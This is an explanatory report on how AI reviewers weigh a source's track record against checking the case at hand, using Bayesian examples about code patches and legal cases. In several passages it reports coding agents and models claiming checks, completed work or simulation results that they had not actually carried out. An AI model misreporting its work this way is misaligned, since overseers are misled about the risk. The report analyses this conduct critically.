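# How language models let track record and similarity replace checking the case at hand

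## Track record, similarity and evidence about the case

Language models increasingly decide whether to accept a piece of work or a factual claim, as when they review code, grade answers or act on the output of other programs. A model can accept a claim because the source has usually been right, because similar cases turned out well, or because it has examined the case at hand. Any of these may be a good reason. Problems arise when a model has considered only track record or similarity but behaves, or reports, as if it had examined the case.

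A model that reviews code might receive a patch, or proposed software change, from a program that has already submitted 200 patches, four of them bad. The model can read the new patch and run the software's tests on it, or it can approve the patch because 98% of the sender's earlier ones were fine. Both methods usually lead to approval, so nobody can tell from the approval alone which one the model used.

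The reviewer in this example is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores, ranks or accepts work. It typically evaluates another model's output against criteria or a rubric, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10, picks the better of two responses, or rates a response against a reference answer. The third format helps most where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

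The sender is an agent, a language model that acts over several steps with tools, memory or other agents. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents plan their own work, edit files and run commands, and the developer's job shifts towards delegating and supervising. A judge can also be an agent, and must be one to run the tests.

### What counts as evidence about this case

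A source's track record is how often it was right or reliable in earlier cases, whether the source is a person, a model or a tool. For the agent above it is 196 good patches out of 200. Getting from there to a probability for the new patch takes a reference class, meaning the group of earlier or similar cases that supplies the probability. The base rate is how common an outcome is in that group, before anyone examines the present case. With all 200 patches as the reference class, the base rate of bad patches is 2%. (Four is a small count, so a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5% could easily have produced it.)

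A forecaster has to choose a reference class, and the choice can matter a lot. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) discusses a publisher who wants to forecast a book's sales. The publisher could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the best estimate of how sales vary, but its members may have little in common with this book. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range.

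The same difficulty arises with patches. Suppose all four of the agent's bad patches changed the login code, and the agent has changed that code only ten times. The base rate of bad patches is then 40% for the login code, estimated from ten patches, and zero for everything else, estimated from 190.

Similarity is how closely a case resembles earlier ones or a typical one, and judging by it requires no counting. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, used the term representativeness for the habit of predicting whichever outcome best fits one's impression of the case, with little regard for how common that outcome is or how accurate such predictions are. For example, a short, tidy patch with a clear description looks like a good patch. That resemblance is evidence of quality only to the extent that bad patches look different, and bad patches from the same agent may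 well be just as tidy.

Evidence is case-specific if it would probably have been different had the claim about this case been false. This definition is based on what philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) apply sensitivity to the scholarly dispute over whether statistics alone can support a court's verdict, but they introduce it with an example about two lottery tickets.

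One lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, its owner hasn't heard the result but can be almost certain that the ticket lost. Most people would still deny that the owner *knows* it lost. Another ticket had a chance of, say, one in a thousand, but its owner has read the winning numbers in a newspaper and the ticket's number wasn't among them. Newspapers make mistakes, so suppose that, given the report, the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that this owner does know the ticket lost.

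The probabilities are equal, so they can't explain the difference. Enoch and colleagues look instead at what each owner would have believed if the ticket had won. The owner who relied on the odds would still have believed that it lost, while the newspaper would very probably have printed the winning numbers and corrected its reader. Philosophers have found counterexamples to sensitivity as a strict condition of knowledge, but Enoch and colleagues assume only that something close to it matters. That weaker assumption is enough for sorting evidence. If the new patch had been bad, the agent's record would still have been four in 200, but a test run would probably have come out differently.

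The sensitivity test classifies some evidence differently from the older psychology. Kahneman and Tversky separate "case data", evidence about the particular case, from "base-rate data", knowledge of how similar cases turned out, and they count what one knows about a novel's author as case data. The sensitivity test counts the author's reputation as part of the track record, because it would be the same however well the new novel sold.

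Verifying a result means doing something that produces evidence about that particular case, such as running the code, re-deriving the answer or reading the cited page. The finished product often doesn't show whether anyone did this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that an agent that only wrote plausible code and an agent that reproduced a paper's number can leave identical files. Only evidence from the run itself can distinguish them. Of the systems surveyed, 83% release their code, but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds (the starting values that let someone else repeat a run exactly). Outsiders can therefore usually read the program but often can't confirm that it produced the result.

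Verification still relies on track records. Enoch and colleagues note that eyewitness evidence is also partly statistical, because a witness's 70% accuracy rate comes from other occasions. We likewise judge a test suite's reliability by how it performed on other patches, but running it also gives a result that depends on the patch being checked.

### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

Bayes' rule is the theorem that governs how a base rate and a piece of case-specific evidence combine. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A 2% chance of a bad patch is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) also sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

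posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis over its negation. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

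A prior is the probability one holds before seeing the next piece of evidence. It can be a base rate, but it can also be the posterior from an earlier test.

The standard illustration is the cab problem from *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue, and the court found that under the same conditions the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

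The prior odds of Blue are 15 to 85. The witness would say "Blue" 80% of the time if the cab were Blue and 20% of the time if it were Green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 60 to 85. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 41%, so it was more probably Green despite the witness's report.

The most common answer, and the median, is 80%, but this ignores the fact that the witness named the rarer colour. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), which uses the same problem with the colours swapped, gives the argument behind this answer, that the witness is right 80% of the time and so this identification has an 80% chance of being right. If the witness looked at 100 cabs in the city's proportions, 15 would be Blue and 85 Green. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Blue cabs "Blue" and wrongly call 17 of the Green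 cabs "Blue", so only 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports would be correct, or about 41%. Of the 71 "Green" reports, 68 would be correct, or about 96%. The witness's 80% accuracy is an average over both kinds of report, and the "Blue" reports are much less reliable than the "Green" ones.

### The patch, worked through

Now suppose the reviewer has a check that catches 90% of bad patches and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Here is what would happen over 1,000 patches from an agent with a 2% rate of bad ones:

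| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad patches | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good patches | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All patches | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

If the check flags the new patch, the chance that it is bad rises from 2% to about 27% (18 in 67). If the check passes it, the chance falls to about 0.2% (2 in 933). A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90 to 5), which raises the prior odds of 1 to 49 to 18 to 49.

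So when a fairly good check flags a patch from an agent with a good record, the patch is still more likely to be good than bad. The flag is a reason to examine the patch more closely, but not a good reason to reject it. If half of another agent's patches are bad, a flag from the same check means a 95% chance that the patch is bad, and a patch that passes still has a nearly 10% chance of being bad. That is about five times the risk of an unchecked patch from the agent with the good record.

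The 90% and 5% are invented for the example, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that real LLM judges make both kinds of error at rates too large to ignore. Most systems that use these judges either treat their output as the truth or apply rough corrections. In this example, treating a flag as the truth would mean treating a 27% chance that it is correct as 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well on every patch. It won't if the reviewer reads less carefully when it knows that the sender is good. If the catch rate for trusted agents dropped from 90% to 50%, with false alarms unchanged, the risk after a pass would be about 1.1% instead of 0.2%. The good record would then affect the result twice, through the prior and, unnoticed, through the weaker check.

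### Three uses of a record

A reviewer can rightly use the track record as a prior, as in the calculation above. Leaving it out would give the wrong answer.

The reviewer can also use the agent's record to decide whether to check at all. At a 2% risk of a bad patch, approving without running the tests may be sensible if the tests take a lot of time or compute and a bad patch is easy to undo, but foolish if the tests are quick or a bad patch would do serious damage. Either way, the reviewer misleads nobody as long as it says the approval rests on the agent's history.

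It is always an error to report a patch as checked after consulting only the agent's record. The report is false even if the patch turns out to be fine, and it misleads readers about the risk. Someone who believes that the check above came back clean will put the risk at 0.2%, but it is still 2%. A reviewer that writes "tests passed" on everything from this agent would have written it about a bad patch too, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Over 1,000 approvals, about 20 patches will be bad, when the reader expects about two. A reader who already knew the agent's record is misled even more, because they now count it twice.

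In this report, substitution is the error of reaching or reporting a verdict as if the case had been verified, when the support is a record, a label or a resemblance. The definition covers reaching a verdict as well as reporting one because a model that ran no test can make this error without writing a false sentence, by being as confident as a clean test would justify.

Coding agents sometimes claim to have made checks that they did not make. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares two versions of a coding system on 510 runs each and counts the runs that ended with a claim of verification but had no relevant check after the last change to the code. There were 22 such runs (4%) in one version and 32 (6%) in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts are approximate because an AI assistant classified the runs and could see the overall results while doing so.

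*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, compares the builders' final reports with logs of what they did. In the tasks that involved creating or optimising an agent, the logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, though the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

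These counts establish false assurance, but they don't show what the agent relied on instead of checking. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, the model does seem to have relied on similarity, since results from earlier versions were evidence about the delivered file only to the extent that the versions were alike. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that someone may accept incomplete work without verifying it, and that mistaken assumptions may carry over into later steps or into another agent's work.

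The opposite error is to ignore the record, as people do when they answer 80% to the cab problem. A reviewer makes this error when it treats a flagged patch from the good agent as 90% likely to be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both errors in one trial. Blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. Concluding that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source ignores the prior probability. If the prior was 1%, the posterior is about 17%. The defence would make the other error if it argued that the match is worthless because some 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match, which leaves the defendant only a 1 in 500 chance of being the source. The match has raised that chance twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000.

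Experiments have tested people and models for errors in both directions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's bias as a systematic, reproducible departure from a computable correct answer, such as a Bayesian posterior. That is a fair standard for probabilities, but it misses some cases where a model relies on track record or similarity instead of checking. For example, a reviewer could correctly put the risk at 2% and then write "tests passed" without checking that they had.

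## When a good record is reason enough not to check

It makes sense to skip a check that would cost more than the loss it can be expected to prevent. A patch from the agent with four bad patches in 200 has a 2% chance of being bad, and the check catches 90% of bad patches. If accepting a bad patch causes a loss of L, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × L, or 0.018L, so it is worth running when L is more than about 56 times the cost of the check. If a check costs $1, the reviewer should skip it for a patch that would cost $20 to fix if it were bad, and run it for one that could cause a $1,000 outage.

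This ignores false alarms. Holding back a flagged patch also causes a loss, k, because somebody has to review it again or do without it. The check flags 67 patches in every 1,000, so it is worth running only when 0.018L is more than c + 0.067k. Even when c is zero, the check is useless if L is less than 3.7k, because a flagged patch has only a 27% chance of being bad and the reviewer would do better to accept it.

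*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves the general version for an agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or hold back. Verification is worth doing only if some result could change what the agent does, so L can be too high for it as well as too low. A patch that passes the check still has a 0.2% chance of being bad, so if L is more than about 470 times k, the reviewer shouldn't accept the patch even after a pass. The reviewer then needs a better check, or should reject the patch without running this one.

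A reviewer's time is also limited. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content. Each simulated reader accepts, verifies or discards an item according to their trust in it, the stakes and the effort they have left. The simulation sets the stakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and only 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. When the stakes are set to zero everywhere, the readers accept everything. These are assumptions, drawn partly from surveys, so they describe a sensible policy better than they describe people's actual behaviour.

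### How little a short clean record proves

The rule needs a probability, and a short record leaves that probability very uncertain. Suppose a new agent's first five patches are all good. If its true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of n good patches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

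For five patches the bound is 45%, because an agent that gets 45% of its patches wrong would still get its first five right about one time in 20.

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting an operation that has had no complications, provided n is above 30. The bound falls below 2% after 149 clean patches in a row and is 1.5% after 200.

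The bound isn't an estimate of the risk, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent (0.15%), while the rate that best fits the data is zero. Instead of using either number, Winkler and colleagues start with a prior whose average is the old agent's risk and arrive at a posterior average of 0.022%.

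That sevenfold fall is due in large part to their prior, which already put most of its probability very close to zero. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients had a reaction, so the data alone are weak evidence that it is safer.

The prior matters even more after five patches. The checking rule should use the posterior average, because expected loss is proportional to the probability of failure. A reviewer who initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now put the risk at 1 in 7, and should check whenever L is more than 8 times c. Another reviewer may have enough experience with similar agents to treat it as equivalent to having seen one bad patch in 50. Five clean patches lower this reviewer's estimate only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 55, and this reviewer should check when L is more than about 61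 times c. The second reviewer can justify skipping many more checks, but almost all of the justification comes from experience with other agents.

Using the upper bound on a test's false-positive rate as a precaution can make a positive result too easy to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects roughly one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have had it. With the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had it falls below 2%, and with Winkler and colleagues' posterior average it is about 5%. A reviewer could make the same mistake by using the upper bound for a tool that has never raised a false alarm.

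### What weakens a long record

A longer record doesn't settle which reference class to use, and the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, though philosophers usually associate it with defining probability as a frequency.

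The choice of group affects when a check is worthwhile. In the login-code example, where the risk is 40%, a check is worthwhile once L is about three times c, instead of 56 times. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A company that merges thousands of patches can find out whether its risk estimates are right on average in many groups of patches, but the reviewer of a single patch still has to pick a group.

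The source may also have changed. If a developer replaces the model underneath the agent, the 200 patches are the old model's record. Factories have long faced this problem with parts from trusted suppliers. When the defect rate is steady, it pays to inspect either every part or none, but a factory that inspects none needs another way to notice when the process changes. A reviewer of patches can do this most simply by checking a few at random, including some that the rule alone would let through.

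Errors are harder to spot when the agent and the reviewer run on the same model, because both may misread a specification in the same way, and the reviewer will then approve the agent's mistake. This lowers the catch rate and also inflates the agent's record, because missed failures are counted as successes. Suppose the reviewer caught only half of the agent's bad patches and nobody found the rest. The four known failures would then be about half of the total, and the true failure rate would be 4%.

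Finally, a source can build a good record in order to exploit it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability, so the other person benefits from building a reputation by supplying accurate information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. An honest source and a patient deceiver would have the same spotless record until the betrayal, so the record has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them. The deceiver also gains most by waiting until L is large, which is when a reviewer most needs the record to be informative.

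### When a check makes the record irrelevant

Once a check has settled the question, a track record adds no further information. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the idea with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should estimate a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise the estimate to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer matters. The time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the time of day.

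Yudkowsky applies this to experts. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to believe those claims because of the arguments. A geologist's bare assertion about rocks therefore deserves more belief than a delinquent teenager's. But if both present equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage:

P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument)

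The equation holds only for a listener who can follow the argument. Even then, an expert's authority still counts for something, because a better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. *Screening Off*, a short reference entry on the idea, states the general condition that expert belief keeps some weight if it is connected with the truth in some way other than through the argument.

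Like the listener, a reviewer who reads a patch and fully understands it no longer needs the agent's record, which was only a guide to what the patch would contain. The record still matters after a test run, because a test can pass a bad patch. After passing the 90% check, a patch from the good agent is still much less risky than one from an agent that fails half the time. Better tests make that difference matter less. If a test misses one bad patch in 10,000, the risk after a pass is about 1 in 470,000 for the good agent and 1 in 9,500 for the other, and a reviewer could ignore both for most purposes.

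A failure can be more conclusive than a pass. If the patch crashes every time on an input it has to handle, it is bad, no matter who sent it. A reviewer that has seen the crash is wrong to accept the patch because the agent has sent 196 good ones.

### Statistical and individual evidence in court

Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed whether a probability is enough for a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a given spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil claim only has to be more probable than not. But Cohen thought it manifestly unjust for A to lose. If the organisers could win against A, they could win against everyone in the seats, and collect 1,000 admission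 fees when 499 people had already paid.

Cohen concluded that the legal standard of proof isn't a mathematical probability. He proposed that the two sides compete on the strength of their cases, so a weak case for one isn't automatically a strong case for the other. The philosopher Ross notes that people without training in philosophy share the intuition about such cases. Psychologists call this intuition the Wells effect.

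Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that statistical evidence is not enough for liability because it lacks a causal connection to the case. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town, so there is a 60% probability that one of its drivers was responsible. Most people are still reluctant to hold the company liable. A witness who thought the cab looked red would help, because its being red would explain why it looked that way. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening would also help, because the party would help to explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis explains neither the witness's impression nor the accident. Thomson argues that without a causal connection of this kind, the jury has no guarantee that its verdict is true, and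 it is just luck if it is.

Statistics can pass this test. Thomson gives the example of a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce differs greatly from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection. An agent's record might pass in the same way if a lasting trait such as thorough testing caused both its earlier successes and the quality of the new patch.

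The record isn't individual evidence under Enoch and colleagues' sensitivity account, because it would be the same if this patch were bad. Their main legal example compares a witness who is 70% reliable with a bus company that owns 70% of the local buses. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would still have been 70%. They also point out that people look for an explanation when the witness is wrong, but see an error based on market share as one of the expected 30%. Similarly, engineers have something to investigate when a check passes a bad patch, but may not when a 98% reliable agent produces one.

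The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, safety, which requires roughly that the belief couldn't easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against counterexamples and doubt that safety has much value here.

The obvious reply is that only probability matters. If a court tried all 1,000 spectators at the rodeo, holding everyone liable would produce 499 mistakes and clearing everyone 501. Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, but says individual evidence is valuable for a different reason. Enoch and colleagues accept most of the reply. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

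Their own reason for distrusting statistics in court concerns incentives, and it extends legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about character evidence. If 98% of the people in a stadium sneaked in and courts convict on that statistic alone, someone at the gate has no reason to buy a ticket, because the court will convict them either way.

For a single decision about a patch, the reply is right. If a record and a test result leave the same probability of a bad patch, they are equally good grounds for accepting it. The case for individual evidence bears on accuracy in two other ways. A record gives every patch in the class the same probability, so it can't pick out the 2% that are bad, and only evidence that varies with the patch can do that. Incentives matter too, because a developer whose agent's patches always go through on reputation gains little from making the next one good. (As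 Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, judging by record also gives newcomers a reason to behave well at first.)

The rest of the dispute is about fairness. A complains that he loses whether or not he paid. A patch can't be treated unfairly, but a student has the same complaint as A if an LLM judge marks an essay by the quality of earlier ones, even if those marks are right on average.

Thomson also discusses what people may *say* when they know only that something is probable. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. He tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and Bert throws the tickets away. Bert has as much right to complain if the tickets lose as if one wins, because Alfred implied that he had inside information when he had only the odds. The more the listener stands to lose, the surer the speaker must be. Someone who put chicken in the icebox this morning can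 normally say that it is there, but they should get up and look if being wrong would cause a terrible loss. A reviewer may accept a patch because of a good record, just as Alfred may bet against Bert because of the odds, but a reviewer who says "I checked it" invites the reader to rely on more than the record.

### An experiment that would reveal substitution

An experiment can separate reliance on the record from reliance on the work. The researcher takes some sound cases and some with a flaw that the model can find, and presents each of them once with a good record and once with a bad one. These are invented results:

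| | Sound cases accepted | Flawed cases accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Bad record | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The model accepts three times as many flawed cases when the source has a good record. It is no worse at telling sound cases from flawed ones, even though the gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 50 percentage points to 35. That gap is a poor measure of ability when one of the rates is close to 100%.

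Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, offers a better scale. Suppose the model gives each case a quality score, the scores for sound and flawed cases each follow a bell curve, and the model accepts every case above a threshold. Its ability to tell sound cases from flawed ones is the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations. We find this distance by converting each acceptance rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracting the position for flawed cases from the one for sound cases. With a good record this gives 1.64 − 0.25, and with a bad one 0.52 + 0.84. Both come to about 1.4, so the model's ability hasn't changed. The good record has lowered the threshold by about 1.1 standard deviations.

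If the model had accepted 85% of the flawed cases from good sources, the distance would have been only 0.6. That would be a real loss of ability, which we would expect if the model read trusted work less carefully.

Even if a good record only lowers the standard for acceptance, this matters to people who see only the verdicts, because an acceptance becomes weaker evidence that a case is sound. A sound case is 3.5 times as likely to be accepted as a flawed one when the record is bad (70 to 20), but only 1.6 times as likely when the record is good (95 to 60).

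Whether the lower bar is a mistake depends on the flaw. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, Bayes' rule supports a lower bar for sources with better records. The records in the experiment are uninformative by design, but the model has no way to detect that, so using them shouldn't count as an error. If finding the flaw settles the matter, as a repeatable crash does, the record should make no difference and 60% is far too high. The experiment should therefore use decisive flaws, and the researcher should first confirm that the model finds them when it sees no record.

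A reversed-history test uses only two of the four combinations: flawed work from the source with the good record and sound work from the source with the bad record. The invented model accepts 60% of the flawed work and 70% of the sound work. A model that judged only by record would accept all of the flawed work and none of the sound work.

Acceptance rates alone can't show how the model reached its verdicts. Suppose it ran a perfect check on 40% of the cases from good sources and accepted the rest without checking. It would accept every sound case and 60% of the flawed ones, which is close to the first row of the table. The researcher also needs logs of what the model ran and the model's account of why it accepted each case. If the account lists the unchecked cases as accepted on the source's record, the model may have been applying the checking rule sensibly, but if it lists them as checked,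 the model was substituting the record for verification.

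## How models weigh base rates against evidence about the case

A reviewer that sees a flag on a reliable agent's patch can give the agent's record too little weight or too much. Psychologists have studied both errors in people since the 1960s, and many tests of language models adapt their experiments.

### Base rates in human judgement

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky showed people short personality sketches and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any sketch, the second group's odds should have been more than five times the first group's, but the average answers were about 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. People used the base rate when they had no sketch. After reading a deliberately uninformative sketch, however,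 both groups answered 50%, when the first should have stayed at 30% and the second at 70%.

Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let whatever seems most relevant dominate. A base rate can therefore matter if it seems to bear on the case. In another version of the cab problem, the two companies are the same size but Green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, apparently because people now took the statistic as information about the drivers.

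Koehler argued in a 1996 review that the literature had overstated how much people neglect base rates. People seldom ignore them completely, and how much they use them depends on the task. Outside the laboratory, it may be unclear which base rate applies or whether it is reliable, so the textbook answer isn't always the right standard. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, adds that the classic demonstrations mostly use low base rates, which cover only a small part of the range of possible problems. Older research found the opposite error, conservatism. People who watched someone draw poker chips from a bag of unknown mixture revised their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough.

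### Measuring the two weights

Grether, an economist, proposed in 1980 a form of Bayes' rule that can describe all of these faults. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition, and each term then gets its own weight:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

A researcher collects many judgements and estimates a and b by regression. Bayes' rule is the case where both are 1. If a is below 1, the person or model neglects the prior, and if it is above 1, they overuse it. The weight b does the same for the evidence. For the flagged patch, with prior odds of 1 to 49 and a likelihood ratio of 18, the choice of a makes a large difference even when b is 1:

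| Weight on the agent's record (a) | Probability that the flagged patch is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 5% |

To measure how much weight someone gives the prior and the evidence, an experimenter has to vary the two separately, because a single answer can fit different pairs of weights. A reviewer who says 72% may have given the record half its proper weight, or may have used the record correctly and given the flag 1.7 times its proper weight. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) varies the prior and the evidence separately in a task that economists devised for people. A roll of 1 to 3 on a ten-sided die selects cage A, and any other roll selects cage B. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. If six draws with replacement give three of each letter, the probability of cage A falls from 30% to 23%. Changing the rule for the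 die would change the prior without changing the evidence.

*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates that people in one experiment gave the prior a weight of 0.68 and the evidence a weight of 2.2. With those weights, a person would put the risk of the flagged patch at about 98%.

Shavit argues that this equation leaves out a second base rate. Suppose one kind of compiler warning appears on 24 patches, 18 of them bad, and another kind appears on eight patches, six of them bad. Each warning means a 75% chance of a bad patch. A reviewer who goes by how many bad patches carried each warning will think the first is three times as strong, because they have forgotten to divide by how often the warning appears at all. Bayes' rule contains both corrections:

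P(bad | warning) = P(warning | bad) × P(bad) / P(warning)

Classic base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to P(bad), the base rate of the outcome, while the other error is giving too little weight to P(warning), the base rate of the cue. Shavit assigns a separate weight to each base rate and shows that one of the most successful formulas for how people judge associations between a cue and an outcome amounts to setting both weights to one half.

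Regressions on odds can't detect this error in a rating, because P(warning) divides both the probability that the patch is bad and the probability that it is good, so it cancels from their ratio. Shavit has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that uses graded ratings instead and would show whether the two weights vary independently in people.

### When the prompt contains all the numbers

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing the base rate had little effect on models' answers, which depended more on how closely the evidence resembled a typical case. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely.

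Current models can do the calculation almost exactly if they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that nothing a model had learned in training would help. The prompt gave a prior for each class, every relevant distribution and the results so far, and the model had to state the posterior. When models answered directly, the probability they gave to the true class after a few experiments was on average over 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, making only arithmetic mistakes, and one, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent throughout.

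Filbry and colleagues also built a harder version, in which no formula gives the posterior and the natural method is to simulate. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method, but when it couldn't run code, it made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

A model may also use different probabilities in different chats. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, nearly every model's answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases. When they asked in a single chat, Gemma-4-31B's answers broke those rules in only one of 30 cases. The base rate a model states in one chat therefore does not reliably predict the one it will use in the next.

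Telling a model to be Bayesian works less well than letting it calculate. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has models judge a defendant's guilt as a prosecutor or defender presents evidence, and all of them departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it. Huang and colleagues tried prompts meant to reduce bias on judgement problems that included base-rate neglect and anchoring, and accuracy fell by 4.4%. They used GPT-4o-mini and two other models that are now old.

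Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, describes a children's puzzle about a card that is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat says the card isn't there. It lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere. Out of 100 hidings, the cat falsely denies having the card in 18 and truthfully denies it in nine, so the card is probably next to the cat, even though the cat usually tells the truth. People do so much better on such problems with counts than with probabilities that sixth-graders given counts do as well as adults given probabilities. Reasoning models from early 2025 sometimes disagreed about the answer to the puzzle. None set out the counts unprompted, and they did so inconsistently when Araya asked them to.

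### When the prior is the model's own

Usually, nobody gives a model a prior, so it has to recall a base rate, work one out, or rely on its initial estimate of the answer.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give to their first impressions. They gave nine models arithmetic problems and recorded how much probability each model put on various answers before it got any help. They then had a tool or a user propose an answer and measured the probabilities again. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127.

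A Bayesian model would multiply its prior odds by a factor that depends on how reliable the calculator is and what errors it tends to make. That factor can be very large, but it doesn't depend on the prior odds, so the weight on the prior should still be 1. Kawada and Kellis found weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model's prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 127 over 137. Before the calculator's report is taken into account, a weight of 0.65 shrinks those odds to about 20 to 1, and a weight of 0.20 shrinks them to about 2.5 to 1.

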